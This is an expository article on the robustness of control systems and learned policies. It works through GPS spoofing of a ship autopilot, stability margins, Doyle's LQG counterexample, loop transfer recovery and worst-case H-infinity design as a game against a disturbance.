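# Robustness of control systems and learned models: from natural errors and measurement noise to adversarial tampering

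## The feedback loop, the learned policy and the errors that reach them

A control system makes a machine or process behave as intended by measuring what it does and correcting it. Thermostats, cruise control and ship autopilots are all control systems. Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that studies them. Engineers design a control system from a model, usually a set of equations, that is always somewhat wrong. The cargo may be heavier than planned, the wind may shift, or the sensor may be off by a few metres. A control system is robust if it keeps performing acceptably despite such departures from its designer's assumptions.

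According to *Feedback Control Theory* (Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum, 1990), engineers have had tractable mathematics for including uncertainty about the machine in the design problem since the early 1980s. The idea has since spread to computer security, where a departure from the design model may be an attack on a sensor or a network, and to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a control rule by trial and error. These fields share the question of what changes when an adversary, rather than chance, chooses the departure.

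### The loop

The plant is the physical system under control. Sensors measure it, a controller turns the measurements into commands, and actuators carry the commands out. On a ship, the plant is the hull in the water, the sensors include a compass and a satellite receiver, the controller is the autopilot, and the main actuator is the rudder. Each movement of the rudder changes where the ship goes, the sensors measure the change, and the cycle repeats.

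With k counting the time steps, engineers write the loop as two equations:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k)

y(k) = Cx(k) + v(k)

Here x(k) is the state, a list of numbers such as position and speed that describes the true condition of the plant at step k. The matrix A describes how the state evolves on its own, and B describes how the command u(k) changes it. The disturbance w(k) is whatever else pushes the plant, such as an ocean current. The second equation gives the observation y(k), which is what the sensors report. C selects the parts of the state that the sensors pick up, and v(k) is the measurement error. The controller computes u(k) from the observations, without access to x(k).

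Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, track real ships with these equations but omit the steering term because they observe the ships from outside. Their state consists of latitude, longitude and the rate at which each is changing. Their A adds to each coordinate its rate times the elapsed time, and their C keeps only the coordinates.

As a thought experiment, suppose a simpler ship is following a straight line in calm water, and let x be its distance from that line in metres. At each step k, the autopilot reads this offset as y(k) and corrects half of it, so u(k) = −0.5y(k). Satellite receivers have a small natural error. *GPS Accuracy*, a US government page, gives an accuracy of about 4.9 metres for a phone under open sky, and Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, assume noise of 6 metres for their model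 ship. If the error is random, independent from step to step and has a standard deviation of 6 metres, the ship wanders around its line with a standard deviation of about 3.5 metres, which is too little to matter to anyone on board.

Now someone transmits a counterfeit signal that shifts every fix by 1,000 metres. After one step the ship is 500 metres off its line, after two steps 750, after ten steps 999. By then the fix shows the ship almost exactly on course. The autopilot has worked perfectly. A sudden jump of a kilometre might alert the crew, so a careful attacker would shift the fix gradually, but the ship ends up in the same place. (Such signals exist outside thought experiments, and one preceded the grounding of a container ship in the Red Sea in 2025.)

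Bhatti and Humphreys, who write that "fraud is different from faults", represent the false signal as one extra term in the measurement, alongside the noise. The noise has a known spread, but the attacker chooses the value of the extra term.

### A learned policy in the same loop

In reinforcement learning, nobody needs to write down A and B. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its rule to collect more. The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the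 next state depends only on the present state and action.

The learned rule is the policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

This is the same loop in different notation. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, describes the MDP as a discrete, stochastic version of the control engineer's optimisation problem. The policy replaces the controller, the action replaces u(k), and the transition function combines A, B and the disturbance. The measurement error v(k) has no counterpart because the policy in a standard MDP receives the true state. Researchers who want to study false observations therefore have to add them to the model.

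The two kinds of controller are also trusted for different reasons. A control engineer derives the rule from a physical model and can often prove properties of it. The evidence for a learned policy is mostly the return it earned in training, which usually takes place in simulation because trials on real hardware are expensive. According to the survey, performance drops significantly when the policy is then run on the real machine. The survey groups the differences from training conditions by where they enter: the transition probabilities, outside forces on the plant, the policy's actions, or its observations. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark, adds latency, meaning delays or irregular timing in the policy's observations and actions.

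### What a claim of robustness contains

For Doyle and colleagues, robustness "requires a controller, a set of plants, and some characteristic of the system", and the characteristic must hold for every plant in the set. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, extended the definition beyond control systems. They called a property of any kind of system robust if it stays "invariant" under certain perturbations, and put the property, the system, the invariance and the perturbations in square brackets for the user to fill in. Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks*, replaced "invariant" with "insensitive" because performance nearly always changes a little.

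For a controller, then, the claim has three parts: a system, a measure of performance J, and an uncertainty set D, the stated collection of departures that the claim covers. Write K for the controller, d for one departure in the set and J₀ for the level that the user requires. The controller is robust if

min over d ∈ D of J(K, d) ≥ J₀

The inequality holds when performance reaches the required level even under the most harmful departure in the set. Nominal performance, which is performance with no departure, can be excellent even when the inequality fails.

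In the ship example without random noise, let J be the share of the passage the ship spends within 100 metres of its line, let J₀ be 95 percent, and let D contain every constant position error of up to 10 metres. A constant error pushes this ship off its line by at most the size of the error, so the autopilot passes easily. If D also contains constant errors of up to a kilometre, the same autopilot fails.

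That is why "robust" tells us nothing unless the set is named. If D contains only the design conditions, every working controller is robust, and if D contains every reading a sensor could give, no controller that depends on that sensor is. Schwarze and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Are bacteria robust?", which nobody can answer without knowing which bacteria, which property and which changes in their surroundings are meant. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) calls a claim with no stated family of perturbations "semantically incomplete". Official language is often less precise. The ISO definition quoted in *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023), for example, refers to maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances" without specifying which ones.

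Choosing a very large set doesn't solve the designer's problem either. Doyle and colleagues point out that a controller designed for a larger set may do worse on the smaller set that matters, and they call such a controller conservative. The designer has to make a judgement about the world to choose D before the mathematics can start.

Three neighbouring words need separating from this one:

- Stability means that the system does not diverge, whereas robustness, as IEEE's *Robustness* puts the difference, means that stability and a defined level of performance both survive a specified class of uncertainty.
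- Adaptation means that the system changes its own configuration in response to a perturbation, which *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022) treats as one route to robustness, the other being a fixed design that copes as it stands.
- Resilience, for many of the scholars whom Schwarze and colleagues review, is the ability to recover after performance has dropped, so that a power grid with rare blackouts is robust and one with short blackouts is resilient.

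### From noise to tampering

The departures can usefully be ordered by how much an engineer can learn about the next one from past experience. Measurement noise is the most predictable, since logging the receiver's output for a day at the quay establishes the scatter of the fixes more or less permanently. Drift is slower and harder to handle. A compass develops a bias, or a current sets the ship sideways for hours, and averaging a few readings does not remove the errors because successive ones resemble each other. Faults, such as a dead antenna or a sensor stuck at one value, are rare, so there are few records of them, but they are not aimed at any target. Model error lies in A and B themselves. Throughout the voyage, a laden ship turns more slowly than its equations predict, and the designer may have no data on the discrepancy because nobody knew to look for it.

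Past experience can be a misleading guide to tampering, because an attacker may study the controller first and then choose the error that harms its performance most, even if that error has never occurred before.

The size of an error and who chooses it are separate questions, so this order is not a scale of size. Raymaker and colleagues report that signal reflections typically shift a ship's fix by metres, while counterfeit signals can shift it by kilometres. But they also note that timing errors, coastal reflections and geomagnetic storms can push non-malicious errors to hundreds of metres, and an attacker can choose an error of five metres. Research on reinforcement learning does not always separate the two questions. *RobustRLlib* groups sensing errors and external attacks together as observation shift, which makes sense for a classification by point of entry. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic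 for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) sorts methods by what the perturbation targets and by how adversarial the method assumes it to be. The second distinction matters because it determines whether probabilities over the uncertainty set are meaningful.

### Average, tail and worst case

Suppose the ship can meet ten patterns of position error, all equally likely, and that J is the percentage of the passage it spends inside its safe corridor. An engineer tests three autopilots, called Brisk, Medium and Cautious. Brisk performs perfectly in nine patterns and fails completely in the tenth. Medium performs somewhat worse than Brisk in those nine but better in the tenth. Cautious performs equally poorly in all ten.

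| Autopilot | J in nine patterns | J in the tenth | Average | Tail (mean of worst two) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 100 | 0 | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| Medium | 80 | 40 | 76 | 60 | 40 |
| Cautious | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

Each scoring method gives a different winner. Brisk has the best average. Medium has the best tail score, which averages over a chosen share of the worst outcomes (here two in ten). Cautious has the best worst case, and if the required level J₀ is 50, it is the only one of the three that is robust over this set, but it is also the one most captains would switch off on an ordinary day.

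Real specifications mix these scores. *GPS Performance*, an archived page with older figures, lists a horizontal error that 95 percent of the time is at most 9 metres as a global average and at most 17 metres at the worst site. The worst-site figure is a worst case over places and a percentile over time, so it does not limit the error in the remaining 5 percent of the time.

The average and tail scores no longer hold once an attacker with a transmitter can choose the pattern, because both assume how often the bad patterns occur. Brisk's average of 90 assumed that the tenth pattern would occur one time in ten. If an attacker produces it every time, the average falls to zero. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes an intermediate approach, distributionally robust optimisation, in which the adversary can choose the probabilities, but only from a known set of distributions.

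The worst-case score for Cautious is 55 whether chance or an attacker picks the pattern from D, because the minimum over a set does not depend on how a member is chosen. This makes the worst-case tools of control theory, such as the H-infinity norm (the largest factor by which a system can amplify the energy of a disturbance), attractive for defending against attackers. However, the score holds only if the attacker stays inside D. For the ship, D was a list of ten patterns that the engineer had thought of, and an attacker can transmit a pattern that is not on the list.

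## Stability margins and a controller that is optimal under noise but fragile

The oldest uncertainty sets still in daily use in control engineering are the gain margin and the phase margin. Each is a single number, and the ship of the thought experiment is enough to calculate both. Its autopilot removes half the offset at every step. Suppose the rudder is stronger or weaker than the designer assumed, so that each correction comes out m times as large as the autopilot commanded. Without noise,

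x(k+1) = (1 − 0.5m)x(k)

The ship settles on its line as long as the bracket lies between −1 and 1, which happens when m is between 0 and 4. At m = 2 it reaches the line in one step. At m = 4 each correction overshoots by the whole offset, so the ship swings from one side of the line to the other indefinitely. Above 4 the swings grow, so the gain margin of this loop is 4.

Delay also lowers the limit on m. The limit falls from 4 to 2 if the autopilot works from fixes that are one step old, and to 1.24 if they are two steps old. With fixes three steps old, the loop is unstable even when the rudder behaves exactly as designed. The phase margin is the extra lag a loop can tolerate, expressed as an angle, where 360 degrees is one full swing. For this autopilot, the relevant swing repeats about every 12.4 steps, and the phase margin is about 75 degrees, or 2.6 steps.

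The general method is to cut the loop at the plant's input, send in a steady sine wave of frequency ω, and compare it with the wave that returns. The complex number L(jω) has a magnitude equal to the factor by which the loop scales the wave and an angle equal to the phase shift. By convention, L leaves out the minus sign that makes the controller oppose deviations. If L(jω) = −1, the wave returns inverted at its original size, the controller's minus sign inverts it again, and the oscillation sustains itself with no input. The distance from L(jω) to −1, |1 + L(jω)|, therefore measures how close the loop is to instability.

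Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980), in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, define gain and phase margins as the smallest change in gain alone, or in phase alone, that makes a stable loop unstable. They quote a military specification for piloted aircraft that requires both margins to allow for model errors, maintenance mistakes, and changes due to weather, manufacturing tolerances and wear. Under this specification, engineers checked aircraft with several feedback paths by varying one path at a time and holding the rest at their design values. Lehtomaki and colleagues object that a change in airspeed alters the effect of every control surface at once.

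Their example has two actuators and two states, and the second actuator also pushes the first state, with a strength of 50. The stability plot, read in the usual way, shows an infinite upward gain margin and a phase margin of 106 degrees. But the system becomes unstable if a little over 8 percent of the first actuator's command leaks into the second with its sign reversed. The margins are correct, but they don't cover leakage between channels.

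### What optimal state feedback guarantees

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the standard optimal controller for a plant with linear equations. In continuous time the plant is dx/dt = Ax + Bu, and the LQR minimises

J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

J is now a quantity to minimize. Its first term penalizes deviation and its second penalizes control effort, with weights Q and R that the designer chooses. The solution is a fixed rule, u = −Fx, which comes from a matrix equation called the Riccati equation. To use it, the controller must have the exact value of every component of the state.

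Nothing in this problem mentions a wrong model. Even so, Rudolf Kalman showed in 1964 that the optimal loop with a single actuator satisfies

|1 + L(jω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency

*Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* derives the margins geometrically, with drawings. The curve of L over all frequencies never enters the circle of radius 1 around −1, which spans −2 to 0 on the real axis. Multiplying the loop gain by m puts the loop on the edge of instability when mL = −1, that is, when the curve passes through −1/m. For every m above one half, −1/m lies inside the circle, so the curve cannot reach it. The loop therefore stays stable if the gain falls almost to half its design value or grows without limit.

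The phase margin depends on the points where the wave returns at its original size. These points lie on the circle of radius 1 around zero and must be outside the forbidden circle, so they are at least 60 degrees away from −1. The loop therefore stays stable under any extra phase shift of less than 60 degrees.

The LQR's margins hold for every plant that meets the standard conditions and for every choice of weights, even though the design doesn't specify them. An engineer who tunes a controller by hand, by contrast, has to check its margins afterwards and may find them poor. Engineers therefore took the LQR's margins as evidence that optimal controllers are robust. P. K. Wong, a student at MIT, extended the gain result to several actuators in 1975. Safonov and Athans (1977), in *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators*, then presented such controllers as robust against a variety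 of large variations in the plant. With several actuators, either all the gains or all the phases may vary together within the limits, but not gains and phases at once.

The title of that paper contains "LQG", a controller that works from incomplete and noisy measurements, but the guarantee in its abstract is for state feedback. Even with full state measurement, the guarantee requires R to be diagonal, meaning that the cost function has no terms that multiply one actuator's effort by another's. Lehtomaki and colleagues construct a case with a non-diagonal R in which an arbitrarily small change of gain destabilises the loop.

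### Adding a filter

Sensors rarely report the whole state. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller fills the gap with a Kalman filter, which runs a copy of the plant's equations alongside the plant and corrects the copy from the measurements:

dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + G(y − Cx̂)

Here x̂ is the estimate of the state. The bracket is the residual, the difference between the sensor reading and the model's prediction, and the matrix G sets how strongly the filter reacts to it. G should be large when strong random forces disturb the plant and small when the sensors are noisy. The controller then applies the LQR's rule to the estimate, u = −Fx̂.

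If the disturbance w and the measurement error v are Gaussian white noise of known intensity, no other controller has a lower average cost. By the separation principle, the designer can compute F as though there were no noise and G as though there were no control problem, and the combination is still optimal. It is also stable if the model is right. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *LQG Robustness* (2008), the whole process is fast and can be automated, which leaves the designer free to think about performance.

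In 1978 John Doyle, later a co-author of *Feedback Control Theory*, showed what happens to the margins with an example small enough to work through by hand.

### Doyle's counterexample

The plant has two states, one actuator and one sensor:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

Without control, any deviation grows. The disturbance w has intensity σ and pushes both states equally, and the measurement error v has intensity 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so q sets the weight on deviation relative to control effort.

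Solving the two Riccati equations gives the control rule u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), and a filter that adds d times the residual to the rate of change of each estimate, where

f = 2 + √(4 + q)

d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

(In this example d is a filter gain, and not a departure from the set D.) Now let the actuator deliver m times what the controller commands. The filter's copy of the plant still contains the design value, m = 1. The plant and the filter together have four states, and their motion depends on the roots of

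s⁴ + (d + f − 4)s³ + (df − 2d − 2f + 6)s² + [d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df]s + [1 + (1 − m)df] = 0

Each root s contributes a motion that changes over time like e^(st), so the loop is stable only if every root has a negative real part. That is impossible unless all the coefficients are positive. Only the last two depend on m, and they give two necessary conditions:

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0, or m > 1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df)

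1 + (1 − m)df > 0, or m < 1 + 1/(df)

With q = σ = 1, both f and d are 2 + √5, or about 4.24, and df is about 17.9. The loop fails once m exceeds 1 + 1/17.9, or about 1.056, so an actuator 6 percent stronger than its data sheet specifies would make it fail. If the actuator is 10 percent stronger and time is in seconds, the deviation doubles about every 7.6 seconds. With q = σ = 96, both f and d are 12, df is 144, and the loop fails once m exceeds about 1.007.

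These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a loop that meets both may still be unstable. The upper limits they give are exact, but the lower limits are too low. For q = σ = 1, the first condition allows any m above 0.875, while a test of the whole polynomial puts the true limit at about 0.92. The table gives the true limits, along with those of an LQR that measures both states of the same plant. The full-state loop has the simpler equation s² + (mf − 2)s + 1 = 0 and is stable for every m above 2/f.

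| q = σ | f = d | LQG is stable for m between | Full-state LQR is stable for m above |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 4 | 0.924 and 1.063 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 4.24 | 0.921 and 1.056 | 0.472 |
| 96 | 12 | 0.937 and 1.007 | 0.167 |
| 9,996 | 102 | 0.990 and 1.0001 | 0.020 |

Even with the best choice of the two weights, the upper limit is only 6.25 percent above nominal. Raising q or σ, which was a customary informal way to make a design less sensitive, makes the problem worse. Down the table, the upper margin shrinks toward zero while the full-state controller becomes more tolerant of gain errors.

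The LQG loop also has a smaller phase margin. With q = σ = 1, the full-state loop remains stable with up to 62 degrees of extra phase lag, while the LQG loop tolerates only 9 degrees.

Lehtomaki and colleagues explain that an LQG loop keeps the LQR's margins, but at a point inside the controller, where no physical error occurs. The margins would hold at the plant's input only if somebody updated the filter's model whenever the actuator changed, and in practice the filter keeps the old model. When the actuator pushes harder than that model predicts, the excess enters the residual, and the filter corrects its estimate as it would for random noise. But the excess is proportional to the controller's command, so the error in the estimate affects the next command, which in turn affects the next error.

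A controller that responds optimally to random noise can thus have almost no tolerance for a small error in the model. The LQG controller is optimal on average over Gaussian noise w and v, but this does not guarantee that the system stays stable when the gain differs slightly from 1. An ordinary manufacturing error that makes an actuator slightly too strong can therefore destabilize the system without any adversary.

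A loop's phase margin can increase while the delay it can tolerate shrinks. For the full-state loop on Doyle's plant, raising q from 1 to 1,000 increases the phase margin from 62 to 87 degrees but reduces the tolerable delay from 0.27 to 0.045 seconds, because the loop reacts much faster.

### The dispute of the 1970s

The argument over LQG was several years old when the counterexample appeared. *Editorial*, a short history of stability margins by Safonov and Fan (1997), traces the warnings back to 1971. That year, Rosenbrock and McMorran objected that the theory ignored the essential requirement that a system keep an adequate stability margin under all combinations of changes in loop gain.

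The trials that followed were disappointing. In simulations of moderately rough seas, an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft ended with a call for "common sense pragmatic techniques" to modify designs based on pure theory. Safonov and Fan attributed these problems to neglect of margins in systems with several loops. Lehtomaki and colleagues report that the submarine's control loop became unstable when one of two actuators saturated. A saturated actuator delivers less than the controller commands, which is equivalent to a reduction in m.

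Critics pointed out that LQG theory did not address gain and phase margins, which classical engineers had handled for decades. Doyle (1996) recalls in *Robust and optimal control* that defenders could point to the guaranteed properties of LQ regulators as a sign of inherent robustness. The counterexample defeated that defense, because the guarantee applied to a controller that hardly anyone could build. Doyle later judged that the guarantees were of "no practical value" and called the whole notion of guaranteed margins "a bit silly". That seems too harsh, because the theorem is correct and the state-feedback loop it describes became the target for the repair that engineers tried next.

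The counterexample is unusual in that a single disturbance pushes both states equally, and Lehtomaki and colleagues call it extreme. But they also reproduce the plot of an LQG design from the literature with a phase margin below 10 degrees, and they warn that the response of such designs over time can look quite reasonable.

The MIT lecture gives another example, a cart balancing a pendulum. The LQG loop is stable at a gain of 1, but a tiny change in either direction makes it unstable, more or less regardless of the weights. This fragility is partly due to the plant, which has an unstable pole at 5.6, so a small deviation grows like e^(5.6t), and a zero at 5, which makes the cart move the wrong way at first. For a plant with an unstable pole p and a zero z of this kind, every stabilising linear controller brings the loop within |p − z|/(p + z) of the critical point. That distance is about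 0.06 here, whereas an LQR loop is guaranteed to stay at least 1 away.

However, Lehtomaki and colleagues note that some LQG loops have better margins than their full-state counterparts. The lecture also concludes that fragility "is not always an issue", so a designer has to check each case.

### Buying the margins back

If the loop is fragile because the filter relies too much on its model, a designer can reduce that reliance by deliberately misstating the noise when designing the filter. *Robustness with observers* (Doyle and Stein, 1979) described a procedure of this kind, which later became known as loop transfer recovery. In the usual version, the designer adds fictitious noise to the filter's model at the same point where the actuator's command enters, then computes the optimal filter for the modified model. As the fictitious noise grows, the loop approaches the one that full state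 measurement would give, and the margins approach the LQR's.

This treatment works well on Doyle's plant. With q = 1 and the filter's noise acting only on the second state, where the command u acts, the upper gain limit is only 1.08 at a noise intensity of 1. It rises to about 6 at an intensity of a million, with a phase margin of 51 degrees, and to about 167 at a trillion, with a phase margin of 61 degrees. The direction of the noise matters as much as its size. In the table above, the upper margin shrank as Doyle's σ, which acts on both states, grew.

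However, recovery makes the filter suboptimal for the real noise, so the average cost rises. In *A generalization of the Linear Quadratic Gaussian Loop Transfer Recovery procedure (LQG/LTR)*, Noll plots the original LQG cost growing without limit as the recovery becomes complete. The filter's gain becomes so large that it reacts strongly to the real sensor's noise. Noll proposes using the recovery procedure only to set the degree of robustness, then searching for the controller that achieves it at the lowest LQG cost. This controller performs better, but the separation principle no longer applies and the computation is much harder.

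The procedure also requires a minimum-phase plant, which excludes plants that first respond in the wrong direction, such as the cart with its pendulum or an aircraft that dips before it climbs. It restores the margins at the plant's input or at its output, but not necessarily at both, so a loop that tolerates a wrong actuator gain may still not tolerate a wrong sensor gain.

*About the loss of robustness of the LQG/LTR compensator* (Ursu and Toader, 2026) reports a more awkward failure, with figures reproduced from an earlier study of an active suspension. The mass that the suspension carries is uncertain, and the figures are the largest changes from its design value that each controller tolerates.

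| Controller | Increase in mass | Decrease in mass |
|---|---|---|
| LQ, full state | 382% | 100% |
| LQG | 3.31% | 100% |
| LQG with recovery | 523% | 0% |

Recovery removed the weakness that the designer knew about but created one on the other side, where the LQG controller had been safe. A change of mass alters the plant's own dynamics as well as the effect of the command, so good gain margins, which cover only changes in loop gain, do not guarantee stability when the mass changes. Ursu and Toader's explanation is less convincing than their table. They argue that a simplified single-mass model loses stability when the real parameters are smaller than the modelled ones, but the model's equations give a stable loop for every positive mass, damping and sensor scale.

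In 1980, studies at MIT found that the standard adaptive controllers, which retune themselves as they run, also had almost no robustness. By then much of the field had shifted its attention from optimality to robustness. In 1981 George Zames introduced the H-infinity norm to control theory, which let designers state the uncertainty at the start of the design and minimise the worst case.

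## Worst-case gain: treating disturbance as an opponent

The H-infinity norm replaces LQG's average over random noise with a worst case. On the ship of the thought experiment, both the average and the worst case take a few lines to calculate. Let x again be the ship's distance from its line, now in continuous time. Let u be the sideways speed that the autopilot commands and w the sideways speed that the current adds:

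dx/dt = u + w, with u = −kx

The autopilot measures x exactly, and the designer chooses only k. A larger k brings the ship back faster but uses the rudder more, so the designer tries to keep the response z = (x, u) small. Its size at each moment is x² + u².

### Two norms for one loop

Push the ship once, sharply, so that it jumps one unit off its line. It returns as x = e^(−kt), and the total response is

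∫(x² + u²)dt = (1 + k²)∫e^(−2kt)dt = (1 + k²)/(2k)

This is the square of the H2 norm. It also equals the long-run average of the squared response when w is white noise of unit intensity. *Benign Geometry and Distributional Robustness of H2 Synthesis* (Sharifi Kolarijani, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2026) gives both of these standard interpretations. The squared norm is therefore the LQR's average cost, or noise cost for short. Its derivative, (1 − 1/k²)/2, is zero at k = 1, where the noise cost is 1.

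For the H-infinity norm, w may be any signal of finite energy, where energy means ∫w²dt. The norm is the smallest γ for which

∫(x² + u²)dt ≤ γ²∫w²dt

holds for every such w when the ship starts on its line. Because of the square, a norm of 1.41 means that the response can have twice the energy of the disturbance. If w is a steady wave of frequency ω, the loop multiplies its energy by (1 + k²)/(ω² + k²). That factor is largest at ω = 0, which is a current that keeps pushing the same way, so the norm is √(1 + 1/k²). At k = 1 it is 1.41.

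Both norms summarise the same curve of response against frequency. White noise contains all frequencies equally, so the H2 norm adds up the whole curve, while the H-infinity norm takes its highest point. An adversary with limited energy would concentrate it all at the frequency where the curve peaks. In *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control*, Pai, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) therefore describe H-infinity control as treating w as an adversarial input with bounded energy.

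A model error can worsen control performance without moving the poles, the numbers that determine how fast deviations die out. *Worst-Case Finite-Horizon Analysis of Perturbed LQR via Performance Estimation Problem* (2026) gives a two-state example in which the most harmful error leaves both poles unchanged but raises the LQR cost by strengthening the second state's effect on the first. Measuring gain reveals this kind of harm, which checking the poles would miss.

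### Model error as a disturbance

A bound on the H-infinity norm can also guarantee stability despite some model error. We can treat everything the model leaves out as a second system, Δ, which takes in the response z and returns a disturbance w. The designed loop turns w into z with gain at most γ, and Δ turns z back into w with gain at most δ. By the small-gain theorem, the combination is stable if both systems are stable and γδ is less than 1.

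The reason is a geometric series. A disturbance of size 1 has size at most γδ after one trip round the loop, at most (γδ)² after two, and so on, so the total is at most 1/(1 − γδ). The argument depends only on the gain of Δ, so Δ may be nonlinear, change with time, and contain unidentified dynamics. It also assumes that every returning signal adds to the last one, although in practice some would cancel.

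For the ship, let the missing part be w = αx + βu, so that the true equation is dx/dt = αx + (1 + β)u. Here α is a tendency to drift away from the line, β is an error in the rudder's strength, and the gain of Δ is √(α² + β²). With k = 1, the theorem guarantees stability for any Δ with a gain below 1/1.41, or 0.71. This limit is exact, because with α = 0.5 and β = −0.5, which give a gain of 0.71, the equation becomes dx/dt = 0.5x − 0.5x = 0 and the ship never returns to the line. A controller with k = 5/3 has a norm of 1.17, which raises the limit to 0.86. With the same α and β, it brings the ship back at a rate of 0.33.

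Often the designer knows more about Δ than its size. Suppose a loop has two uncertain components with separate errors δ₁ and δ₂. The rest of the loop multiplies the signal by 0.1 on the way from the first to the second, and by 10 on the way back. A full trip multiplies it by 10 × 0.1 × δ₁δ₂, so the loop stays stable as long as both errors are below 1. But the small-gain theorem guarantees stability only for errors below 0.1, because the largest gain in the loop is 10. This lower limit is necessary if a tenth of the first component's input can leak into the second component's output, as in the aircraft example of Lehtomaki and colleagues, but unnecessarily strict if no such path exists. In 1982 Doyle introduced the structured singular value, μ, to take account of which errors are possible. It is 1 divided by the size of the smallest error that has the permitted structure and destabilises the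 loop. In this example μ is 1, compared with an ordinary gain of 10. Computing μ exactly is very hard for large problems, so engineers work with upper and lower bounds.

Designers at first combined structured uncertainty mainly with H-infinity performance. In *Robust ℋ2 Performance*, Paganini (1995) showed that they can also combine it with the white-noise criterion, using tests of the same computational complexity. Paganini presented this as a return to the field's original problem, LQG's lack of guaranteed stability margins.

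### The game

Suppose the designer wants a worst-case gain of at most γ. Moving everything to one side, the requirement is that

∫(x² + u² − γ²w²)dt ≤ 0 for every w

We can treat this as a game between two players. One chooses the control u to make the integral small, and the other chooses the disturbance w to make it large, with a penalty of γ² for each unit of energy in w.

The solution needs one trick, which is to add the rate of change of px², where p is a constant still to be found. Since d(px²)/dt = 2px(u + w), expanding the squares confirms that

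x² + u² − γ²w² + d(px²)/dt = (u + px)² − γ²(w − px/γ²)²

as long as p²(1 − 1/γ²) = 1. The terms in xu and xw match for any p, and this condition makes the terms in x² match. It gives

p = 1/√(1 − 1/γ²)

Integrating both sides over a voyage that starts on the line gives a px² term that is zero at the start and cannot be negative at the end. The controller's best choice is u = −px, which makes the first square vanish, so k = p. The right side is then minus a square, so the integral cannot exceed zero whatever w is, and the loop meets the requirement. The opponent's best reply is w = px/γ², a push away from the line that grows with the ship's distance from it. If the ship is on the line, the best reply is to do nothing, because the penalty for any push would exceed the gain.

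The formula for p works only when γ is greater than 1, because no controller can get the gain below 1. To hold the ship against a steady current, any autopilot must command u = −w, so the response to a long, steady push has at least as much energy as the push. As γ approaches 1, k grows without limit.

For γ = 1.25 the steps are:

1/γ² = 0.64, and √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6, so k = 1/0.6 = 5/3

noise cost = (1 + 25/9)/(10/3) = 34/30 = 1.13

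worst-case gain = √(1 + 9/25) = √1.36 = 1.17

Choosing k = 5/3 instead of the noise-optimal k = 1 raises the noise cost by 13 percent and lowers the worst-case gain by 18 percent. The opponent's reply at this γ is w = 1.07x. Under this disturbance, the ship still returns to its line with k = 5/3 (dx/dt = −0.6x), but with k = 1 it drifts away (dx/dt = 0.07x) and the opponent's payoff grows without bound.

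| γ in the game | k | Noise cost | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (no opponent) | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.32 |
| 1.25 | 1.67 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| 1.06 | 3 | 1.67 | 1.05 |
| 1.005 | 10 | 5.05 | 1.005 |

The first reduction in worst-case gain barely raises the noise cost, but the last one triples it and lowers the gain by less than 5 percent.

The game also produces a more robust controller than the designer required, with a worst-case gain of 1.17 instead of 1.25. If 1.25 is enough, k = 4/3 achieves it exactly, with a noise cost of 1.04. Designers can find such a controller directly by minimising the noise cost subject to a limit on the H-infinity norm, which is called mixed H2/H-infinity control. This problem is hard for larger systems, so Pai and colleagues follow a classical approach and minimise an upper bound on the noise cost. For this ship, their equations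 again give k = 5/3, where the bound is 1.67 and the actual noise cost is 1.13. Their main theorem shows that every point where the gradient of the bound vanishes is a global optimum, so a program that improves the controller gain in small steps cannot settle on an inferior one.

### Nobody need be hostile

The identity with the two squares holds for every w, whether it comes from a storm, a modelling mistake or a saboteur. The opponent is a device for finding the largest value of an integral. Parrilo (2019), in *(Robust) Control Theory Fundamentals*, groups robust control with dynamic games as problems with several decision makers, although the designer may be the only real one. Economists use the same device to handle doubts about their models. Hansen and Sargent, in *Recursive robust estimation and control without commitment*, derive robust rules "by pretending" that a sequence of opponents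 distorts the model, while keeping it within a set of similar models.

Ghai, Snyder and colleagues (2020) point out in *Generating Adversarial Disturbances for Controller Verification* that the H-infinity disturbance is an equilibrium strategy only when the costs are fixed and the controller is itself an H-infinity controller. They wanted to test finished controllers whose inner workings they could not inspect, so their program learns from a controller's commands which disturbances raise its cost. On randomly generated linear systems and on a simulated quadrotor in wind, the learned disturbances did more harm than the H-infinity disturbance. An engineer who tests another kind of controller against the H-infinity disturbance alone may therefore overestimate its robustness.

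A designer can even arrive at k = 5/3 without imagining an opponent. Let w be plain white noise again, and let C be the total of x² + u² over a long voyage. The LQR minimises the expected value of C. A risk-sensitive controller minimises

(2/θ) log E[exp(θC/2)]

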